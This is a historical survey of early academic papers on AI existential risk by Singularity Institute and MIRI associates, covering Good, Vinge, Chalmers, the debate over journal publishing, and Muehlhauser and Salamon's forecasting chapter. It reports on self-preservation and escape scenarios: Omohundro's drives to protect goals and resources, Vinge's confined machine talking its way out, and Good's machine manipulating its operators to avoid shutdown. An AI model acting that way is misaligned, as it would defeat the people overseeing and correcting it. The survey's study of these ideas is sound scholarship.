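# Survey papers that brought LessWrong's AI risk arguments into academic print, 2011 to 2014

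## The Singularity Institute and the AI risk argument before 2011

Between 2011 and 2014 a few researchers, most of them working for or with a small Californian nonprofit called the Singularity Institute, wrote papers on the danger that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might pose to humanity. Much of the material was already several years old and had developed on blogs, mailing lists and forums. The papers restated or reviewed it in a form that academic books, conference proceedings and journals accept.

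Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI who never attended high school or college, co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 with money from Brian and Sabine Atkins. It was originally meant to speed up AI development. But Yudkowsky came to think that a capable enough system could be dangerous, and by 2005, when the institute began operating in Silicon Valley, it was working on that danger instead. From 2006 it ran a conference, the Singularity Summit, at first with Stanford University and with funding from the investor Peter Thiel. The institute stayed small, and in 2011 its offices were four apartments in downtown Berkeley. In December 2012 it sold its name and the Summit, and a month later it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI.

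Most of Yudkowsky's readers knew him from the Sequences, several hundred linked essays on rationality, minds and AI that he wrote from 2006 to 2009. Many of them were written for Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson and sponsored by the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. In February 2009 he opened LessWrong, a group blog and forum where anyone could post. Much of the Singularity Institute's thinking appeared there and drew criticism.

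Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, two of the later papers' main authors, worked at the institute. Muehlhauser joined in 2011 and became executive director that year, and Salamon was a research fellow. Kaj Sotala, a Finnish researcher and a regular on LessWrong, wrote for the institute from outside. Roman Yampolskiy was a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician, worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom had founded.

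### The argument in four steps

Their argument starts with the claim that human-level AI is possible. They usually called such AI artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning a system that performs at or above human level across a wide range of domains, unlike a chess program, which handles only one. Brains are physical systems and evolution produced them without foresight, so nothing in principle should stop engineers from matching them.

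Such a system may then improve itself quickly. People use their intelligence to design AI, and a machine that does this better than they do can build a better machine, which can build a better one still. This feedback process, in which AI systems soon far surpass humans, is called the intelligence explosion, and the machine it eventually produces is called a superintelligence.

An advanced AI's goals need not match ours, because intelligence helps a system achieve its goals without determining what they are. Yudkowsky added that human values are too intricate to capture in a short, simple specification (a thesis known as the complexity of value), so a programmer who tries to write them down will probably leave out something important. He used the name Friendly AI for an advanced AI with stable goals that benefit humans, and thought designers would have to aim for it from the start.

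A system with almost any final goal will achieve it better if it continues to exist and controls more energy and matter. Subgoals like these are called convergent instrumental goals. A superintelligence that pursued them without caring about people could use up the resources people need to live, even without malice.

The argument depends heavily on how fast AI systems improve. If they improved slowly, people would have time to notice and correct bad goals while the systems were still weak.

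### Where the steps came from

The AI risk argument predates LessWrong. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician Irving John Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, he concluded that such a machine would design better ones and set off what he named an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good gave the explosion only a few paragraphs, and most of the monograph presents a theory of memory and meaning in networks of neurons. He also took an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world and suggested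 that the machine would be worth a million times as much, though he admitted that the value might be negative.

The proviso about docility contains the whole problem of control, but later writers have tended to omit it. Chalmers's 2010 article, discussed below, and MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* both quote the passage but stop just before the condition. Good himself addressed control in earlier and later remarks, which Muehlhauser, posting on LessWrong as lukeprog (2012), collected in *AI Risk & Opportunity*. In 1959 Good wrote that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. In 1970 he explained that switching off the power might fail because the machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and later replace them with robots.

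Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer at San Diego State University, presented *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) at a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre. He expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised to see it before 2005 or after 2030. He based the date largely on the steady growth of computer hardware. He thought Good had caught the essence of the runaway but had not followed up its most disturbing consequences, which for Vinge included the physical extinction of the human race.

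Vinge also criticised two obvious remedies, confinement and built-in rules. He argued that a machine could escape even if people locked it up and only read its answers. He compared it to a prisoner whose jailers think a million times more slowly. Over some years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner could surely find "helpful advice" that would also lead to escape. Rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less able, Vinge argued, and competition would then favour machines without them. He acknowledged that the Singularity might never come, because if single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, the hardware of 1993 might be ten orders of magnitude short of a brain.

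The academic record on goals starts later. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) listed machine intelligence and nanotechnology among the technologies that could decide whether humanity has a future. In one of his scenarios, a badly programmed superintelligence is asked to solve a mathematics problem and converts the solar system into computing hardware, killing the person who asked. Bostrom was then in Yale's philosophy department, and the *Journal of Evolution and Technology* peer-reviewed the article. A year later, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) gave an example that has stuck because the goal is so harmless: a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips turns first the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories.

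The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, gave a reason to expect this across many designs. He posted the paper in November 2007, and it was published the following February in the proceedings of the first conference on AGI. By a "drive" he meant a tendency that a system will have unless its designers explicitly counteract it. He argued that a system that seeks goals will try to model its own workings and improve them. It will come to represent its goals as a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a score, and will protect that function from change, since a future self with other goals would not serve the present ones. It will also protect itself from harm, acquire resources and try to use them efficiently. Omohundro applied this to sufficiently advanced systems "of any design", with a few exceptions in which a system might change its own goals.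 That claim is too broad for his argument, which assumes that the system seeks goals. Someone who doubts that advanced AI must be goal-seeking in this sense need not accept the rest.

Yudkowsky combined these arguments in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Oxford University Press published in 2008. He warned readers against judging machines by human standards. People place the village idiot and Einstein at opposite ends of the scale of intelligence, but they are close together on the scale of possible minds, so an AI that improves steadily may seem to leap from one to the other. He also gave the best-known statement of the point about indifference, that the AI need not hate you to harm you, because you are made of atoms it can use for something else. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig cited the chapter in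 the 2009 edition of their textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. They also raised the objection that complexity theory limits how efficiently any algorithm can solve certain problems, so there may be no intelligence explosion if those limits are tight enough.

### Chalmers in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*

The academic publications before 2011 were scattered, and philosophers had mostly ignored them. David Chalmers, a philosopher known for his work on consciousness, changed that after an invitation to speak at the 2009 Singularity Summit in New York set him thinking about the subject again. His talk became *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010), an article of nearly sixty pages. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Marcus Hutter (2012) called it the first comprehensive philosophical analysis of the subject in a respected philosophy journal.

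Chalmers wanted a version of Good's argument whose premises an opponent could reject one at a time. He used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

1. AI will exist before long.
2. If AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
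3. If AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after that.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, which is cautious by the standards of the people he was writing about. Each premise also includes the condition "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a shortage of resources or a decision not to continue.

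Chalmers supported the first premise by appealing to evolution, which produced human intelligence blindly, and to whole brain emulation, which means running a detailed computer model of a scanned human brain. He supported the second by arguing that people will probably build AI by an extendible method, meaning one they can easily improve, as they can most programs. He granted that emulation is not clearly extendible, because copying a brain more exactly does not make it cleverer, though a fast copy might help to find a method that is extendible.

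The third premise is the explosion itself. It rests on what Chalmers called a proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. The outcome depends heavily on whether this holds. If each generation of machines is 10 per cent more intelligent than its makers, on some scale where that makes sense, then after 49 generations the machines are more than a hundred times as intelligent as the people who started the process. If the gain instead halves each time, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5, which is Chalmers's own example of diminishing returns, the machines never get more than about 21 per cent above the starting point, however many generations follow.

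He thought the first pattern more plausible, and noted that it needs to hold only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence. But his support for it is thin, because he relies on a single comparison between two humans to support a thesis about a long series of machines. He argues that Alan Turing differed only slightly from an average person in design ability, yet Turing designed the computer while the average person designs nothing of importance.

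Chalmers had a better answer to readers who deny that intelligence is one measurable thing. The argument requires only a capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming ability, and a link between that capacity and others that people care about. He left open whether programming ability would bring scientific or political ability with it. He put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half, and thought that if anything prevented an intelligence explosion, it would most likely be that people or machines chose not to continue.

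Chalmers then discussed what designers could do about the danger. He distinguished internal constraints, which concern the AI's own makeup and values, from external ones, which concern its relations with people. He referred readers to *Creating Friendly AI*, a book-length document the institute had put online, for a much fuller treatment of values.

The journal invited commentaries, and Chalmers (2012) answered 26 of them in *The Singularity: A Reply*. By his count, about four writers thoroughly endorsed the singularity, about eleven more were sympathetic, three were mild sceptics and about seven were wholehearted sceptics. Only three of those seven engaged with his arguments in detail. One was the AI researcher Drew McDermott, who objected that a series of ever-smaller improvements reaches a limit. Chalmers replied that he had defined each step as an improvement of at least a fixed size.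 This answers McDermott's formal point, but Chalmers acknowledged that a critic can still deny that steps of that size will continue.

In the same reply he said he had written the article because others had discussed its main themes at length, "but often in non-academic forums and often in non-rigorous ways", and he wanted to give the discussion a firmer footing and bring it to academic philosophers and scientists. Bostrom and Omohundro were exceptions. About twelve of the commentaries dealt mainly with whether a singularity or AI would happen at all, and only three, including one by Yampolskiy, dealt mainly with how to handle one.

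### The papers

Two of the papers that followed are chapters in *Singularity Hypotheses* (2013), a volume that Eden, Moor and colleagues edited for Springer. One is Muehlhauser and Salamon's "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import", a title first used for a January 2011 extended abstract in Salamon and Bostrom's *The Intelligence Explosion* (2011). The other, *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012), by Muehlhauser and his colleague Louie Helm, argues that human values are complex and difficult to specify. People usually cite the chapters as 2012, the book's copyright year, although the hardcover came out in April 2013.

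Armstrong and Sotala examined the record of AI forecasts in "How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To" (2012). They later wrote "The Errors, Insights and Lessons of Famous AI Predictions" (2014) with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, also of the Future of Humanity Institute. Sotala and Yampolskiy reviewed proposed remedies in "Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk" (2014).

| Authors | Year | Venue | Type of work |
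|---|---|---|---|
| Muehlhauser and Salamon | 2012 | *Singularity Hypotheses* (Springer) | Argument built on a review of evidence |
| Muehlhauser and Helm | 2012 | *Singularity Hypotheses* (Springer) | Philosophical argument with a survey of psychology and neuroeconomics |
| Armstrong and Sotala | 2012 | *Beyond AI: Artificial Dreams* (conference proceedings, Pilsen) | Analysis of a database of predictions |
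| Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh | 2014 | *Journal of Experimental & Theoretical Artificial Intelligence* | Method for assessing predictions, with case studies |
| Sotala and Yampolskiy | 2014 | *Physica Scripta* | Literature survey |

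## Whether to publish in academic venues, and how the papers got there

In early 2011 Muehlhauser was new to the subject. He had quit an IT job to write about Friendly AI, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI) had accepted him as a visiting fellow, and he had never published in a philosophy journal. In a LessWrong post, *How SIAI could publish in mainstream cognitive science journals* (2011), he nevertheless told the institute to change how it published. He wrote that after ten years it had nothing in an established peer-reviewed journal, unlike almost every other research institute of its age.

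He had read about 80 per cent of the literature on machine ethics, the academic study of how to make machines behave ethically, and thought it had not yet caught up with where Yudkowsky was in about 2001. He did not defend that comparison in the post. But if it was right, the institute was partly to blame, because it had never put its ideas into the language machine ethicists used and the journals they read.

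Muehlhauser expected several benefits from academic publication. Many donors can tell a conference paper from a journal article, and the institute's views would look "less cult-like" in a journal. Staff would spend less time explaining, for example, why one cannot simply program an AI to maximise human happiness, because they could hand over a short, well-cited answer instead of dozens of interdependent blog posts. Able outsiders might start to help, and published arguments would attract criticism, some of it useful.

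### Muehlhauser's advice

Muehlhauser wrote that the easiest way to publish in a journal is to be a respected academic with a long record, or to find a co-author who is. Anyone else, he wrote, has to read hundreds of articles to learn the style, place the paper within the existing literature, and send a good third draft to the philosophers it discusses. He suggested starting with less prestigious journals and working up to ones like *Minds and Machines*. He added that people who disliked this work could team up with someone who enjoyed it.

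Muehlhauser showed what the work involves with Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a 2004 paper on how to design an AI's goals around what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. The paper, which was not written for a journal, introduces the word "volition" with an example in which you want a diamond hidden in one of two boxes. You choose box A because you guess the diamond is there, but it is in box B, so in a sense you want box B. Muehlhauser pointed out that philosophers already had words for this. They would say that you desire the diamond as an end and box A as a means, and that you are wrong about where the diamond is.

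Yudkowsky also used "extrapolation" both for correcting a mistake about means and for changing what a person wants as an end, which philosophers treat as separate things. He wrote "spread" and "muddle" where they would write "uncertainty" and "inconsistency". A journal would expect him to adopt the usual terms or argue that they were inadequate.

Besides satisfying referees, the translation into standard philosophical terms made existing objections easier to find. Philosophers would call Yudkowsky's proposal an idealised preference theory of value, and they have long-standing objections to such theories that the 2004 paper does not answer. Wei Dai, a LessWrong regular, searched for the term after Muehlhauser used it in the comments and found that some of his own objections to Yudkowsky repeated the standard ones.

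Yudkowsky agreed that the paper needed rewriting but doubted that philosophers were the right readers. He wanted to reach the general public and competent AGI researchers, and he worried that philosophers would turn Friendly AI into a field where people gain prestige by writing papers that are hard to read. Muehlhauser replied that AGI researchers read *Minds and Machines* and *IEEE Intelligent Systems*, so the style he recommended was the way to reach them. Yudkowsky also said that only he and the researcher Carl Shulman could write such papers, and that he was busy with a book.

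### The reasons against

By 10 April 2011 Muehlhauser had heard enough objections to post a list of four, *Reasons for SIAI to not publish in mainstream journals* (2011). According to the list, articles on websites, including Yudkowsky's work and Bostrom's preprints, seemed to have drawn more attention and done more good than journal articles. Journal articles also take a lot of time, money and expertise, and their authors have to get past reviewers' biases and the journals' aversion to novelty. The last objection was that it is easier to collaborate with established academics and influence them heavily, as Shulman was already doing. When asked for a fuller argument, Muehlhauser said he would probably not take the time.

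Readers could check only the first of Muehlhauser's reasons, and the evidence they brought to the comments was mixed. One had just read a doctoral dissertation from Rutgers, which has one of the highest-ranked philosophy departments in the world. Its introduction listed as inspirations John Stuart Mill, John Rawls and Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI*, which had appeared only online. Another found on Google Scholar that Yudkowsky's two chapters in *Global Catastrophic Risks* already had more citations than his much older online tutorial on Bayesian reasoning. A third pointed out that Bostrom's preprints had presumably gone on to appear in journals, so they were no argument against publishing there. That seems right. An author who posts a preprint and then publishes it in a journal gets both the web audience and the journal's approval, and the main drawback is the extra labour, which was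 Muehlhauser's second reason.

The fourth reason also had a drawback, because Shulman's academic collaborators had usually credited him in the acknowledgements rather than as a co-author. The arguments spread, but the institute gained little standing from them.

In the comments, one reader also gave the best defence of peer review in the dispute, writing that referees stop an author from misdescribing other people's positions or reviewing the literature selectively. Specialists can catch these faults themselves, but readers from other fields cannot, so for them it matters whether a paper has passed review. Others replied that the mathematician Grigori Perelman had posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture online without publishing it in a journal, and that the delay at several journals averaged well over a year.

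### "A terrible discussion forum"

The argument resumed in June 2012, when Alyssa Vance posted *Why Academic Papers Are A Terrible Discussion Forum* on LessWrong. Vance objected that papers appear months or years late, that few people outside universities can access them, that almost nobody reads them, and that academia selects for conformity. The institute's ideas had not come from academia. Muehlhauser, by then executive director, answered point by point in the thread *academic papers are a terrible way to discuss Friendly AI* (2012).

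He conceded most of the description. Nearly all discussion of Friendly AI took place elsewhere, he wrote, and the day before he had spent three hours talking with Yudkowsky, Salamon and the researcher Paul Christiano and covered more than a 20-page paper could. Most of the institute's papers borrowed heavily from mailing lists and LessWrong posts. But he said nobody was waiting for papers before making progress, because the papers served other purposes. They were meant to interest clever people whom easier methods would not reach, save staff from explaining the same things in conversation, gain some credibility, show that the institute could do serious research, and force its authors to write clearly and cite their evidence. Later in the exchange he remarked that he had not thought of listing original research as a purpose and would not add it now, though it sometimes happened.

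Vance asked why anyone should bother with a journal if most people read the papers on the institute's own website. Another reader answered that academics would rather cite a journal article than a paper on a website, and might be more willing to read the web copy if a journal had also published it. Someone else thought it was difficult to get an idea into academia but that this had to happen only once, since academics would then pass the idea on among themselves.

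Muehlhauser also said that papers had already recruited people. When Vance asked who, Muehlhauser named Nick Beckstead and Jason Matheny, who he thought would not mind, and said he did not yet have permission to share the other names. *Astronomical Waste*, which Bostrom wrote at Oxford, had brought in both. His public examples therefore showed that a good philosophical paper can recruit able people, but not that the institute's own papers had done so.

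Vance had just heard from a graduate student who spent hundreds of hours over a year trying to publish one paper. Muehlhauser replied that academics put up with this because their careers depend on particular journals, whereas the institute's researchers could go elsewhere. If a journal wanted 30 hours of revisions that they thought did not improve the paper, they would not bother with it. This saved time, but it also meant the institute would tend to publish in venues whose referees asked for little.

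### Karnofsky on the institute's output

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, had been asking about the institute's research for some time. In May 2011 he asked Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer and investor who supported the institute, whether the institute had produced any specific papers or tools likely to help make AI friendly. In the transcript, Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), Tallinn says he has limited knowledge of its research and that its most important contribution by far was pointing out the problem. Later that year a LessWrong user asked Muehlhauser what he would do about the institute's "perceived and actual lack of rigor". In *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director* (2011), Muehlhauser replied that he had at first taken this to mean its lack of articles in journals such as *Risk Analysis*.

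In May 2012 Karnofsky explained on LessWrong why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the Singularity Institute to donors. He spent much of the post, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, arguing against the institute's ideas, but he also assessed it as an organisation, in a part that a reader reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute critique* (2012). He thought it published little for the number of people it employed. Its core staff seemed to put more effort into LessWrong posts and rationality training, and he considered "publish more papers" too vague a goal to measure. The institute also had few impressive endorsements, and he thought such large claims should have won more if it had argued them well.

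One of Karnofsky's complaints concerned the Muehlhauser and Salamon chapter. People had referred him to it, a year before Springer published it, as the clearest and most recent account of the institute's basic position. He asked why an advanced AI would have to be an agent, which acts on the world to achieve a goal, when it could be a tool, which works out an answer and displays it, as Google Maps does with a route. He found one relevant remark in the chapter, which cited another paper to say that even a machine built only to answer questions is dangerous. That paper, he wrote, also assumed an agent, though one its makers had confined.

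Muehlhauser, who had seen a draft of the post, told Karnofsky that the complaints were either correct, especially about the institute's past competence, or mistaken but "not addressed by SI in clear argumentative writing". In a longer reply that summer, he granted that the institute had neither the publishing productivity nor the university standing of the Future of Humanity Institute. He said it had concentrated on building a movement because until recently it had lacked the money and people for a research team. He agreed that its arguments were often vague and cited the two Springer chapters among the documents he had written to clarify them. Setting out hundreds of arguments and replies precisely, he said, would need resources that the institute did not yet have.

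In the comments under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), one reader was less enthusiastic about those papers. He told Muehlhauser that they seemed to argue obvious points, such as that people will probably develop human-level AI before 2100, so he had tended to class them "as outreach more than research". He still saw value in them, because he thought that published experts get interviews and panel invitations that others do not. This reason is close to the purposes that Muehlhauser listed for Vance a month later.

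### The Springer chapters

*Singularity Hypotheses* began with an open call for essays. The Lifeboat Foundation, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, posted the call on its website. The editors promised an "edited, peer-reviewed volume" and asked for extended abstracts of 500 to 1,000 words by 15 January 2011 and full essays of around 7,000 words by 30 September. They said they might also solicit critical commentaries on selected essays.

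Salamon and Bostrom wrote the abstract of "The Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import" before the institute hired Muehlhauser as a research fellow in September 2011, the month the essays were due. The full draft listed Muehlhauser as first author and Salamon as second, and no longer listed Bostrom. The only change to the title was the removal of "The". Neither the abstract nor the draft relied on Moore's law, and both argued that digital minds would have an advantage because people can copy and edit software. The abstract said in one sentence that human-level AI might arrive this century, while the chapter has a section on when to expect it.

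In *Draft of Muehlhauser & Salamon, 'Intelligence Explosion'* (2012), Muehlhauser invited LessWrong readers to comment on the chapter while it was under peer review. Some went through it line by line. One noticed that it defined intelligence and AI as though the two were separate ideas, when the second followed from the first. Another asked what "better than chance" means if predictions are probability distributions. A third objected to a sentence implying that humanity gets only one attempt at safe AI. This reader argued that programmers have already failed many times without disaster, and that the real claim is that one failure could be final. Muehlhauser accepted all three corrections.

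A reader who had never read an article about AI before could not see how the conclusion about this century followed from the section meant to support it. Someone else thought the section on AI drives and self-improvement built a lot of speculation on little evidence. One reader suggested citing a review of brain size and intelligence by J. Philippe Rushton, and another warned against it because Rushton's name was "poison". Muehlhauser admitted that the bibliography was full of errors and later corrected it. By 31 March 2012, he had replaced the draft with a preprint.

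Muehlhauser wrote the companion chapter with Louie Helm, whom the institute had hired as director of development the same month it hired him. They circulated it as "The Singularity and Machine Ethics", and Springer published it as "Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics". Neither author had an elite university affiliation, but Muehlhauser thought the chapter looked much less like the work of cranks than *Creating Friendly AI* did.

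In the thread with Vance, he said that when the two chapters were peer reviewed, he received a batch of comments, used the ones he found helpful, ignored the others, and published what he considered much better papers. This was real review but mild, because an author who can ignore comments he thinks useless does not have to satisfy a hostile referee. The volume's editors partly made up for this by printing a critical commentary by the economist Robin Hanson straight after the Muehlhauser and Salamon chapter, so readers could see his objections whether or not any referee had raised them.

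Muehlhauser and Bostrom had written a paper for *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the main American computing society. In June 2012 Muehlhauser thought the magazine might reject the paper because it was too philosophical and had no space to answer every common objection. A paper by the two of them, probably the same one, was later due to appear in the philosophy journal *Think*.

### Eight papers in a year

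According to a 2012 LessWrong post, *Three new papers on AI risk*, the institute's research fellows and associates published five peer-reviewed papers from 2000 to 2011, three in edited books and two in conference proceedings. They expected to publish eight in 2012, four of them in journals.

Eight papers did come out in 2012, but four were conference papers that replaced the planned book chapters. All four chapters, including both of Muehlhauser's, slipped into 2013. Of the four papers the full-time staff had expected to publish in 2012, only one came out that year, an article by Shulman and Bostrom in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. Vance had complained about this kind of delay. It did little harm to readers, who could download the preprints, but it postponed the credibility that Muehlhauser wanted from the papers.

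### Predictions and responses

Armstrong and Sotala's "How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To" appeared in the proceedings of the Pilsen conference in 2012, the first of the five main papers to be published. The institute hired Sotala as a research fellow late that year. *Three new papers on AI risk* lists the paper as peer reviewed for the proceedings. Conference referees usually work to a fixed deadline and can rarely demand a second round of changes, and this paper's referees missed an error in the analysis of predicted dates (discussed below).

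Armstrong and Sotala's article with Ó hÉigeartaigh followed in 2014 in the *Journal of Experimental & Theoretical Artificial Intelligence*. It is the only one of the five papers in an AI research journal. It appeared in a themed issue on the risks of general AI, so the editors were already looking for papers on the subject.

The survey of responses to AGI risk took the longest route. The Computer History Museum's *Luke Muehlhauser*, an undated biography from his time running the Singularity Institute, lists a survey of proposals for dealing with superhuman AI among the papers he was developing. A November 2012 draft, meant for a sequel to the Springer volume, names Sotala, Yampolskiy and Muehlhauser as authors, in that order. In 2013 the institute, by then called MIRI, issued the survey as a technical report by Sotala and Yampolskiy. Muehlhauser, who had joined another of the papers after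 its abstract, was no longer listed as an author.

A technical report gets no outside review unless the institute arranges it. The survey reached a journal after an event organised by the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström. *Physica Scripta*, a physics journal, received it in April 2014 and published it that December as an invited comment, with a corrigendum in 2015. The survey took just over two years to go from draft to print, but spent only eight months of that at the journal.

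An invitation removes the obstacle Muehlhauser listed in 2011, reviewers' dislike of novelty, because the journal has asked for the paper before a referee sees it. A physics journal is still an odd place to test a survey of AI safety proposals. Its usual referees could judge whether the survey was clear and well referenced, but they were less likely to know whether it described each proposal fairly or left out an important one, which are the things that most need checking in a literature survey.

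In 2011 Muehlhauser recommended ordinary submission to a journal such as *Minds and Machines*, but none of the five papers took that route. Bostrom did publish in that journal in 2012, with *The Superintelligent Will*, an article on how an AI's goals relate to its intelligence. He had an Oxford post and a long publication record, which Muehlhauser had said made it easiest to get published.

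## Muehlhauser and Salamon's case for an intelligence explosion

Muehlhauser and Salamon's chapter in the volume edited by Eden and colleagues makes three claims. The first is that there is a substantial chance that people will create human-level AI before 2100. The second is that, if they do, there is a good chance that vastly superhuman AI will follow through an intelligence explosion. The third is that an uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything people value, while a controlled one would benefit them enormously. The chapter is a short review and refers readers to Chalmers and Bostrom for the longer arguments.

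Muehlhauser and Salamon do not assume that machines will be conscious, since a chess program pursues its goal without consciousness, or that technical progress will speed up. They also decline to tell a detailed story about the future, because a story made of many probable steps can still be improbable as a whole. They compare an intelligence explosion to the evolution of eyes or the emergence of markets, which can come about by several routes. The comparison suits their first claim, since there are several ways to build an AI. But their full case requires all three claims to hold. If each had an even chance given the one before, the chance of all three would be one in eight, and Muehlhauser and Salamon do not multiply the probabilities in this way.

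### Human-level AI before 2100

Muehlhauser and Salamon use "AI" to mean AGI. Watson, the IBM program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, does not qualify because it could not do original science.

Most people are overconfident when they state probabilities, and professional forecasters are little better, so Muehlhauser and Salamon distrust everyone's intuitions about when AI will arrive. They still think people have to make predictions, because a decision to fund AI safety research, or not to, already implies some view of how near AI is. They review the available forecasting methods and find a fault in each.

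Experts do poorly on long-range questions, and prediction markets had no record of success in forecasting technology. Extrapolating hardware trends, as Vinge did, may show when computers will be powerful enough for AI, but not when anyone will know how to program them. This method suits whole brain emulation better, because evolution has already produced that software and much of the remaining work is engineering. Another method is to estimate what share of human abilities machines have matched so far, but nobody knows how to list or weigh those abilities, and progress may come in a spurt. For example, someone extrapolating from an infant's progress in calculus might not expect success before the year 3000, even if the child goes on to learn it at seventeen.

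Evolution produced human intelligence, which might put an upper limit on how hard it is to build AI. But this inference is subject to a selection effect, because only a species for which evolution succeeded is around to draw it. The last method is to count research effort instead of years. A man who digs 100 metres of a ten-kilometre ditch in a day should need 100 days to dig the whole ditch, but it will be finished sooner if twenty more diggers join him.

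### The coin-toss model

The only method that the authors turn into mathematics is in a footnote. The field of AI dates itself from a conference at Dartmouth College in 1956, so by 2012 there had been 56 years of work without human-level AI. Suppose that each year someone tosses a coin which lands on "AI" with a fixed but unknown probability *p*. The chance of 56 blank years in a row is then (1 − *p*)^56:

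- If *p* is 90 per cent, the chance is 10^−56.
- If *p* is 10 per cent, it is 0.3 per cent.
- If *p* is 1 per cent, it is 57 per cent.

The record therefore nearly rules out the first two values, but it hardly helps in choosing among small values. A coin that takes 200 years on average to produce AI would give 56 blank years about three times in four, and one that takes two million years would do so almost every time. The record favours the second coin over the first by only about four to three.

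Muehlhauser and Salamon offer the model as a starting point, to be revised in light of other evidence. They mention Laplace's rule of succession, the standard way to turn such a record into a forecast, but do not apply it, so the forecasts below are not theirs. The rule starts from a uniform prior, meaning that before looking at the record you treat every value of *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The chance of *N* years without AI is then the integral of (1 − *p*)^*N*, which is 1/(*N* + 1). After the first 56 years without AI, the chance of *n* more is 1/(57 + *n*) divided by 1/57, or 57/(57 + *n*). The chance of AI within *n* years is the remainder, *n*/(*n* + 57). Counting from 2012, that gives 14/71, or 20 per cent, by 2026, and 88/145, or 61 per cent, by 2100.

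Muehlhauser and Salamon correctly note that the interval between tosses matters little: one toss per decade gives 57 per cent by 2100. They also note that the starting date matters, and name two alternatives to Dartmouth, which make a large difference to the result.

| Start of the count | Blank years by 2012 | Chance of AI by 2026 | Chance of AI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing's paper on machine intelligence, 1950 | 62 | 18% | 58% |
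| Dartmouth conference, 1956 | 56 | 20% | 61% |
| First conference on AGI, 2008 | 4 | 74% | 95% |

The choice of prior matters even more. A uniform prior puts 90 per cent of its weight on yearly chances above 10 per cent, which would have been wildly optimistic even in 1956, although it looks neutral. The Jeffreys prior, a common alternative that gives more weight to values near 0 and 1, lowers the results to 11 per cent by 2026 and 38 per cent by 2100. A reader who starts with even odds that the coin has no "AI" side, and otherwise uses the uniform prior, ends up at about 1 per cent by 2100, because 56 years without AI are 57 times as likely with such a coin as under the uniform prior.

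The model can give anything from 1 to 95 per cent with inputs that look defensible. It also assumes that the yearly chance never changes. The ditch example contradicts this, because the number of AI researchers, who correspond to the diggers, has grown enormously. The footnote is useful because it shows that a long run of failures, though good evidence that AI will not arrive next year, is poor evidence about the rest of the century.

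### Speed bumps and accelerators

Since no forecasting method is reliable, Muehlhauser and Salamon end by listing what might slow or speed up progress. Hardware might stop improving, the easy discoveries might run out, as they have in other sciences, or a disaster might halt research. People might also decide that they don't want to create their own successors, which Chalmers and Hutter had considered the most likely obstacle.

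The list of accelerators is longer. Even slow growth would make computers far more powerful in a few decades, and powerful computers let researchers try more designs. Better algorithms can substitute for better hardware. IBM's Deep Blue used about 1.5 trillion instructions per second to play chess at the world champion's level in 1997, and six years later Deep Junior played at that level with a hundredth of that. Speech recognition and translation had improved most through huge collections of human-made examples. Muehlhauser and Salamon also mention progress in neuroscience, the growth of science in China and India, the money to be made by replacing workers, and the advantage of being first, which could start an arms race.

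Muehlhauser and Salamon conclude that 90 per cent confidence in AI arriving this century would be misguided, given the field's history of false predictions, but that 90 per cent confidence against it would also be wrong. They therefore see a "significant probability" of AI this century, a claim they consider reasonable but admit is not scientific.

The conclusion is modest, and the evidence in the chapter supports it. A 10 per cent chance of something that might end human civilisation is reason enough to study it. Some items on the chapter's lists have held up better than others. Muehlhauser and Salamon gave brain emulation as one of their reasons for confidence because they thought its progress was easier to predict, but nobody has yet emulated a human brain. Hardware, data and commercial rivalry have mattered far more.

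### From human-level to superhuman

The second claim requires a definition of intelligence that does not use humans as the standard. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had collected definitions from across the cognitive sciences and found that they converge on an agent's ability to achieve goals in many kinds of environment. Muehlhauser and Salamon call this ability optimisation power. But if two agents achieve their goals equally well and one uses far less computing time, that one seems more intelligent. Muehlhauser and Salamon therefore follow Yudkowsky in defining intelligence as efficient cross-domain optimisation, which is optimisation power divided by the resources used.

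This has an odd result, which they acknowledge. A machine that gets more hardware becomes more powerful but no more intelligent, although more hardware comes first in their list of the advantages that machines would have over people:

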